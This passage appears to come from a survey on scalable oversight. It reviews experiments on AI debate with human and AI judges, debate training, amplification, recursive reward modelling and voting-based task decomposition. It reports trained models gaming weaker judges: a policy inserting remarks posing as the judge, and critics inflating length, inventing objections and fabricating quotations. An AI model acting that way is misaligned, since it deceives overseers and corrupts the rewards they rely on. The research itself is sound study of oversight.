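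If *d* = 20 and the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, 10,000 debates produce 100 wrong verdicts. An ordinary learner would make about 165 mistakes if we ignore constant factors, while the debaters could make about 2,000. At that rate, a judge who was wrong 5% of the time could leave the debaters with no useful guarantee. The AI judges in Wang's experiments, which had no debaters to help them, were wrong far more often than 5% of the time.

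## Debate in practice: experiments with human judges, AI judges and training

The theory of debate leaves experimenters to test whether reading a debate helps actual judges, human or AI, reach the right verdict, and whether training a model by debate improves its answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but until 2026 most experimenters studied only the judges.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

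Testing debate requires questions with known answers and a judge who knows less than the debaters. The first human experiments used reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for one or two turns about hard questions on long passages, and the arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the judge could not see the text. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the set-up, in which debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotations from it. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for an answer unopposed. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains with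 AI debaters too, again with the text hidden from the judge.

This design favoured debate in two ways. First, the judge couldn't see the story, so any quotation helped, and part of debate's benefit came from supplying evidence, which is easier than exposing errors. The pharmacologist, however, already has access to all 3,000 studies and needs help checking a claim about them. Second, the consultant was an unusually bad adviser, because a judge who always believed it would do no better than guessing, whereas a deployed model chooses its own answer and is often right.

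*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by several of the researchers who later ran Google DeepMind's training study, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Where nothing was hidden from the judge, as in mathematics, coding and logic, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller. Debate also gave little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

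### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. They removed both advantages that the early experiments had given debate. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, gave its own best answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. The tasks, which a program can mark, were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

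Judges were scored by macro-F1, because a judge who approves every answer can have high accuracy when most answers are correct. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). *TP* is the number of times the judge gives that verdict rightly, *FP* the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and *FN* the number of times the judge should give it but doesn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves them all, accuracy is 70%, but the F1 scores are 82% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is 41%.

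The table gives the results for five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The gain is the improvement in macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the answer for itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked the answer (consultancy / debate) |
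|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

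A debater's lead over its judge in solving problems does not explain the pattern. The lead is wider in the last pairing than in the first, yet debate did not help in the last. The fact that a model is better at checking answers than at producing them does not explain the pattern either, because that was true in all five pairings.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic offered a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge to treat the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge. Those judges also checked less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. If an AI critic tells the pharmacologist that the table on page 212 has been misread, she benefits only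 if the critic is usually right about such things and she checks the table herself.

In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing false approvals is more useful than reducing false rejections, because approving a wrong answer rewards the policy for producing it.

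Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. A judge who read only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with one who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The useful protocol that needed the fewest resources was therefore an answer, one independent criticism and a verdict. This result applies only to labelling finished answers, and Elasky and colleagues do not extend it to training.

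These results suggest that debate is limited by model capability on tasks like these. More argument from a weak critic did not help, and on the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not make consultancy as effective as debate. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako had tried smaller models, pairing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. They found no meaningful gain over consultancy, even when each debater wrote four versions of a speech and used the highest-scoring one. The gains came with more capable models, but the test problems had also changed.

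However, there were only five pairings, and both parts of the condition failed in the same two. The experiments therefore can't show whether a better critic would have been enough for a judge that often fails to check. Judges that gained from debate ended up within three points of the critic's score. On this evidence, debate can raise a judge to about the critic's level but not above it, so the judge will probably miss any mistake the critic can't recognise.

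Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage before relying on debate. This measurement requires some cases where the correct answer is already known. For the liver report, someone would have to collect similar reports that experts had checked in full, and hope that the critic performs as well on reports that haven't been fully checked.

### Human judges who already have an opinion

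Judges in the early experiments usually had no prior view about the story, which they had never read, but real overseers often have a view before they start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

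In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main debate experiment, each of 92 people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had to defend one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

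Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 judges switching to the right answer and four switching away from it. Most of the improvement came from judges who started with a false general belief about the subject, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. In a separate group of 80, accuracy barely changed with consultancy (51% before, 49% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

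The gain is statistically significant, but final accuracy is low. Judges chose between two options and gave 53 right answers out of 92, which pure guessing would equal or beat about 9% of the time. Debate removed some misconceptions but did not make these judges reliable. Carro and colleagues did find ways to get higher accuracy from the same verdicts. Among judges who had read a debate in any of the single-topic experiments, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Combining verdicts in groups of three, with more weight for confident judges, brought accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the question with one another did not improve accuracy.

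Results for AI judges were mixed. With no opinion planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume the benefits of debate carry over from people to AI supervisors. But even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the human judges were after their improvement. Its training had probably covered most of the facts already, so debate could add little and could lead it into errors.

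When three AI judges, all copies of one model, had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, because those in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. By contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given invented personas. Adding judges therefore helps only if their errors differ, and computation used to run more copies of one judge may be wasted.

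All these debates had assigned sides, so the judge could not simply trust the AI. In practice a judge can always do that, and it is hard to improve on. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a language model they knew was usually right. Half also read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate of one turn each.

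People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. It also made people less inclined to follow the model in general.

As models improve, a judge's general scepticism prevents fewer errors and adds more. Suppose that reading both sides makes a judge catch half of a model's wrong answers but reject 5% of its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge avoids 12.5 errors per 100 questions and adds about four. If the model is right 99% of the time, the judge avoids half an error and adds about five. Reading both sides may still be worthwhile when the rare error is dangerous, as it could be with a drug that damages the liver. But an experiment that reports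 only average accuracy would show the judge doing worse with the stronger model, and the same experiment with the weaker model would show a large improvement.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the overseer knows. In a shorter version published in 2026, they say their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight more broadly.

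### Training a model by debate

Even if debate helps a judge on a fixed set of answers, it might fail in training, where the model adapts to whatever earns reward. Radhakrishnan trained debaters in 2023, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first significant improvement from such training, on reading comprehension questions, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Their debaters had to argue for assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

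Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, meaning training didn't change it. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model oversaw a stronger one for most of the training.

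Each round of training went as follows:

1. The policy, playing Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same policy, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
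5. The training algorithm adjusts the shared network to make high-scoring solutions and high-scoring critiques more likely.

For comparison, the researchers trained the policy with RLAIF, which leaves out Bob, and with RLVR, which uses the answer key. In debate training, they used the answer key only to measure what was happening, not to train the policy.

On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% under RLAIF, 74.7% under debate and 77.3% under RLVR. Debate therefore closed about 45% ((74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63)) of the gap between RLAIF, which uses an AI judge, and RLVR, which uses an answer key. Debate's lead of two percentage points over RLAIF comes from four debate runs and three RLAIF runs. Kenton and colleagues caution that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

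The methods differed more after accuracy peaked. Accuracy then fell under RLAIF, even as the reward kept rising, but stayed near its highest level under debate. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. A method that keeps accuracy stable is therefore more useful than one would judge from the two-point difference alone.

Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF but held for much longer under debate. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks written as though they came from the judge or an opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from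 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not learn to insert such remarks. She still took shortcuts, but Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped.

Two remedies that used less compute and had no critic did worse than plain RLAIF. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. In the other, Alice had to lay out her solution in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

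Debate training takes more compute than RLAIF. It needs more steps to reach peak performance, partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and partly because only about half of each batch improves Alice's solutions. Giving Alice and Bob separate networks would double the memory required. The software is also more complicated. A large developer could seemingly manage all of this, so compute is probably no longer the main obstacle to trying debate on tasks of this size.

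### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs for the same study, critiques had no length limit. Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was impressed by long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They think that without a restriction of this kind, exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models.

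The 150-word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. A critic who has found the misread dosage table might have to explain what the table measures, which row the report used and why the conclusion depends on it.

Critics were less restrained in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to raise baseless objections in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct work. Kenton and colleagues point to one difference between the studies. The policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its easier problems, so the researchers had weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so its surest way to win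 is to invent them.

Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because a judge that rejects many correct solutions can still reject wrong ones more often, which leaves a correct solution as Alice's best chance of reward. Developers who only want good solutions might accept this, but they would have little reason to trust the judge's verdicts, and the reward becomes less informative about correctness as the judge gets worse.

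Telling the critic to be honest did not solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic, Bob, to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training, Bob often did. But because agreeing earned no reward, by the end Bob rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack.

They then weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob now fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question. Letting Alice rebut him helped, making the policy nearly as accurate with the weakened judge as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that a rebuttal is useful mainly when the critic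 has learned to deceive and the judge can't detect the deception alone. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments weren't trained to win, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, which Alice has no reason to dispute.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested how good Bob could become by freezing Alice and rewarding him for classifying her solutions correctly, using the answer key. He learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could therefore recognise errors, and part of the difficulty was getting a noisy or stubborn judge to accept what he had found. A more capable judge, unlike a more capable critic, might remove that difficulty.

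It is also unclear how much training the critic needs, if any. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and concluded that Alice and Bob must learn together. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many candidate responses and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it added little. If an untrained critic is enough, developers could avoid much of the extra cost and much of the incentive for Bob to deceive.

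### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one in which debate training helps make a system honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument needs debate to supply a reward developers can trust. It also needs assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

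The experiments mainly provide evidence about the reward. Elasky and colleagues show that a capable critic can improve a weaker judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues show that the improvement can survive training on mathematics. A program can check the answers to all these tasks. The safety case matters most for research, planning and reports like the pharmacologist's, where persuasive writing is harder to tell apart from sound reasoning. Kenton and colleagues consider transfer to such tasks the most important open question. Their judge also marked only the final answer, so Alice could earn full reward for a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. A safety case that depends on honest explanations would need a judge who marks the explanations too.

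Convergence means that training settles on strategies close to the best available to each player, which the theorems about debate assume. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching Alice from one point in training against Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later points. Both players improved at first. After about 40% of training, their win rates were fairly stable, and they did not cycle through strategies. But a player can stop improving before it reaches its best strategy. Bob was not fully using his ability to spot wrong answers, and accuracy levelled off below the RLVR result for unknown reasons. If that gap persists with longer training, the method has an error floor like the one in curve 3 of the opening section, and only a better critic, judge or set of rules would lower it.

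The exploration assumption is that the policy tries enough kinds of behaviour during training for the reward to discourage the bad ones. The reward could not correct a policy that behaved well throughout training and badly afterwards. In the closest test so far, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in her solution. Training then taught her to ignore it, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. The reward could correct her because she misbehaved openly from the start. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave to later work the bad behaviour that a model has learned and may hide.

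The experiments barely address obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano encountered in human debates about physics. The 2026 studies mostly used problems with solutions short enough for one critic to read in full, and Elasky and colleagues say the theoretical analysis of obfuscation does not directly apply to their protocol. But Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, which theorists designed to resist obfuscation. Their tasks involved reasoning over long texts, with answers that could be checked. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still reported misaligned incentives. This one attempt does not refute the theorem, which guarantees that good strategies exist but not that training can find them.

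## Amplification: building a strong overseer from many calls to a weak one

Another way to help the pharmacologist is to give her assistants instead of an opponent. She cannot read 3,000 studies in an afternoon, but she might list the questions that decide whether the liver report is right, give each one to a copy of a model she trusts on small questions, and reach a verdict from the answers. This is called amplification. It depends on decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it. Far more model calls are available now than in 2018, but it isn't clear that good decompositions have become easier to find. Most of the disagreement about amplification is about whether people or models can find them for the questions that matter.

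### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification. It involves a person, *H*, and a model, *X*, which at first answers at random.

1. Decompose: *H* receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. Answer: the current version of *X* answers the subquestion. *H* reads the answer and may ask another, up to a fixed number.
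3. Combine: *H* uses the subanswers to answer the original question.
4. Distil: training adjusts *X* so that it gives *H*'s final answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. Repeat with the improved *X*.

Distillation, the fourth step, trains one model to directly give the answers that a slower, larger process produces. In the first rounds *X* is useless, so *H* can answer only the questions that need no help, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into pieces that *X* has just learned to handle, and *X* learns those answers too. The team only has to do a little better than *X* alone, and Christiano and colleagues think even a 10% improvement would be enough to train on.

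They tested the loop on five puzzles. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a particular item will be after, say, 50 shuffles. The decomposer asks where the item will be after 25 shuffles, then where an item starting there will be after another 25. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The loop learned almost as quickly as ordinary training, but used about twice the computation per question.

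A short hand-written program, not a person, played *H* in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say that their results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments showed that the loop is stable when someone already knows how to split the problem.

### Humans consulting humans

Christiano had described the ideal behind this loop in 2016. In his thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this recursive arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

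Nobody could build HCH, which is an infinite tree of copies of one person. It defines what the trained model's answers are supposed to approach, namely what a person would conclude if they could delegate to any number of copies of themselves. This lets us separate the worry that training might fail to approach HCH from the worry that HCH might itself give bad answers, which perfect training would reproduce.

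*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model *M*, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). In the full proposal, Amp(*M*) also periodically inspects *M* during training.

### What a tree costs and what distillation saves

Suppose the question about the liver report splits into ten subquestions, each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level contains a million questions, and the whole tree needs 1,111,111 calls. If people did the work at ten minutes a call, judging one report would take about 185,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work. Training would require thousands of such judgments.

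Distillation avoids most of this. The process starts with a model *M*₀ that can answer the smallest questions. *M*₁ learns to imitate a coordinator with ten calls to *M*₀, *M*₂ learns to imitate a coordinator with ten calls to *M*₁, and so on up to *M*₆. If each stage uses 10,000 training questions and each question takes 11 calls, one to coordinate and ten to answer, the six stages take 660,000 calls plus the compute for training. That is fewer calls than one complete tree, and afterwards *M*₆ answers each new question in one call. Answering 10,000 questions with complete trees would take about 11 billion calls.

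The saving comes from running only one level at a time and relying on the previous model for everything below it, so the previous model's errors pass into the next one. In the puzzle experiments, *X* was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on each level of question than *X* was on the next easier level, because each correct answer required several correct subanswers.

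How fast errors grow depends on how the subanswers combine. Suppose the smallest questions are answered with 99% accuracy, errors are independent, and an answer is right only if all ten of its subanswers are. Accuracy is then 90% one level up, 37% two levels up and 0.004% three levels up. If a coordinator instead asks nine workers the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and the coordinator takes the majority answer, the error falls from 10% to about 0.09%. Recent debate theory uses block sensitivity to measure how fragile or robust a way of combining answers is.

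A majority vote can't correct an error that every copy makes. If *M*₁ mistakes doses per kilogram of body weight for total doses, *M*₂ will learn from answers that contain the mistake, and so will every later model. An answer key would expose the mistake, but amplification is meant for questions that have no answer key. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn its goal from how *H* splits questions and weighs the answers, so *H* is also the only safeguard against drift.

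### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a related method in which the assistants help the user score work instead of producing it. The user first trains an agent *A*₁ on tasks simple enough to score unaided. *A*₁ then helps the user score the work of *A*₂, *A*₂ helps with *A*₃, and so on. For example, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each assistant's task is easier than writing a novel, and the user trains the assistants by the same method.

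Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes, it damages the liver" takes as much work as finding out. They expect the assumption to hold again if the user asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. Debate researchers later found a serious exception in obfuscated arguments.

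The user must also think of everything worth checking. If the assistants examine plot, characters and grammar but nobody looks for plagiarism, training may well produce an agent that plagiarises. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of checks and another criticise it for omissions. They leave open whether errors would accumulate from agent to agent or whether training could dampen them. If the accumulated error stays bounded, an argument by induction could justify trusting every agent from *A*₁ to the last. Otherwise, the user does a smaller share of the work at each stage and relies more on assistants whose reliability nobody has established.

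### Ought's experiments with people

The puzzle experiments had not involved people, so Ought, a research non-profit, ran experiments with people instead of a model. It studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained tasks for workers who don't know the wider context.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one subquestion at a time and generally had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. Ought (2018) reported that questions one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up this way. Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought was confident that they could solve such questions reliably with more practice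 and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and doubted that the sessions had reached the difficult part.

In a second set of experiments, programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in a relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to a stranger. After 281 turns on 40 puzzles, the players had solved four. Some received a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. In a chain of 41 people, a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody had time to find it. But the relay was a poor test of decomposition, since some players could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and most had no chance to develop a shared method.

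Ought then switched from producing answers to checking them, which is closer to the pharmacologist's task. In Ought (2020), people judged claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review wrote a claim, supported it with subclaims, and backed those with short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Different participants judged separate steps, and a claim passed only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

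With no supporting argument, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the settings for pooling people's judgments after seeing the results, and two other settings it reported gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. There was also too little data to show whether two levels of argument worked better than one, the comparison that matters most for amplification.

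The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. A number on page 212 of the liver report could mislead in the same way if its meaning depends on a definition in an appendix and a footnote 100 pages earlier. The tree's verdict could then be wrong even if every worker did their step competently.

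These results made amplification look impractical at the time. Factoring multiplied the human work even on questions that didn't need it, and an exponentially large tree was infeasible. Language models could not yet do the work instead. When Ought tried to automate the splitting of compound factual questions, it reached 30% accuracy on a standard test set. The obvious shortages were of labour and model capability, but the film review results suggested that decomposition itself might also be a problem.

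### A million steps without an error

By 2025 models could do the workers' part. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

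In the MAKER system, each call produced only one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The reply had to give the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the prompt for the following move. A single mistake would have ruined the solution, so the system repeated the call for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every alternative.

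Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then the chance that the vote settles on the right move is

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong move *k* ahead, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. Each sequence that ends with the right move ahead pairs with exactly one that ends with the wrong move ahead, so the odds in favour of the right move are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1. At 99% accuracy, that is 99^*k* to 1.

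| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong decisions per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% | 4.1 |

Making about four times as many calls therefore cuts the expected errors by a factor of nearly a million. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model whose typical replies were wrong about once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, *k* = 3 leaves about 0.001 expected errors, and the run finished without an error.

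Small steps make the voting affordable. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would write the correct sequence so rarely that votes for it would almost never accumulate. Solving the puzzle that way would cost well over 10,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

Before counting votes, the system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to around one in ten, because once a model's reasoning became confused, it tended to keep repeating itself. Discarding these replies barely changed the average accuracy. It mainly reduced the number of steps on which several replies were wrong together, which happened more often than it would have if the errors were independent.

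Such steps are the weak point of the method. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Copies of one model often share their errors, and more computation can then make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some step and its wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

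*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, by Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), covers more complicated arrangements, in which agents hold separate subclaims and checkers test small groups of them. It uses the theory of error-correcting codes to predict when the checks will settle nearly all the subclaims and when they will leave a cluster unresolved no matter how many rounds are run. If a checker tests whether a whole group of steps is valid, a pass clears every step, but a failure identifies the faulty step only if all the others are already known to be sound. The theory allows agents to stay silent and messages to get lost, but it assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct, which is reasonable when a program does the checking. For an overseer of persuasive models, confident wrong answers and shared mistakes are a bigger risk, and the paper leaves both to later work.

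The million-step result answers an objection that many people would have thought fatal in 2018, that a long enough chain of fallible steps must fail. It does not address Ought's question, because the decomposition was given in advance. Every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and every step was the same kind of step. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate a model's ability to carry out a plan from its ability to think of one. They also built a more general version in which agents propose ways to split a task and vote on them. Its first results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but the method for splitting a long multiplication is already well known and taught in schools. They say the central open question is whether some important problems have no usable decomposition, or none that anyone could find.

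For the liver report, voting would work well on the clerical parts. A thousand calls to the weak model could extract the dose from each table, and agreement among them would be some evidence that the dose is right, because correct replies would match. Voting is harder to apply to judgments such as which studies are comparable or whether a missing control group matters. These have no standard list of steps, and two good answers may be worded differently.

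### The dispute over decomposition

In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the answer was already obvious from ordinary working life, because companies have every incentive to divide intellectual work well and still do it badly. In his example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in law. This happens even though both want a good contract and people have had centuries to improve the arrangement. He saw Ought's relay as another case. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that puzzles got solved when one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn.

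A commenter who had worked on hardware design gave a reason from his own projects. The best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something else. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explained things to one another until each understood most of the project. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

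Wentworth's other objection is that the tree selects for errors that people are likely to repeat. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the assigned question and replies, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The worker above passes the message on if it seems compelling, whether or not it is true. A tree with a million leaves will produce many such messages, and those that reach the top will be the ones best at getting people to repeat them, even if nobody in the tree intends any harm. This selection can be strong. In an invented example with six levels, a false message that each coordinator passes on half the time reaches the top in 1.6% of cases, and one that each coordinator passes on 90% of the time reaches it in 53%.

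Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI alignment, replied that human organisations are a poor guide because their members want different things. In economic theories of why firms are inefficient, the losses come from conflicting interests, and most would disappear if everyone shared a goal. Copies of one person come much closer to sharing a goal than employees do. Coordination would still take effort, but HCH has unlimited free labour for it. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, and mainly wanted to know why shared goals and free labour would still not be enough.

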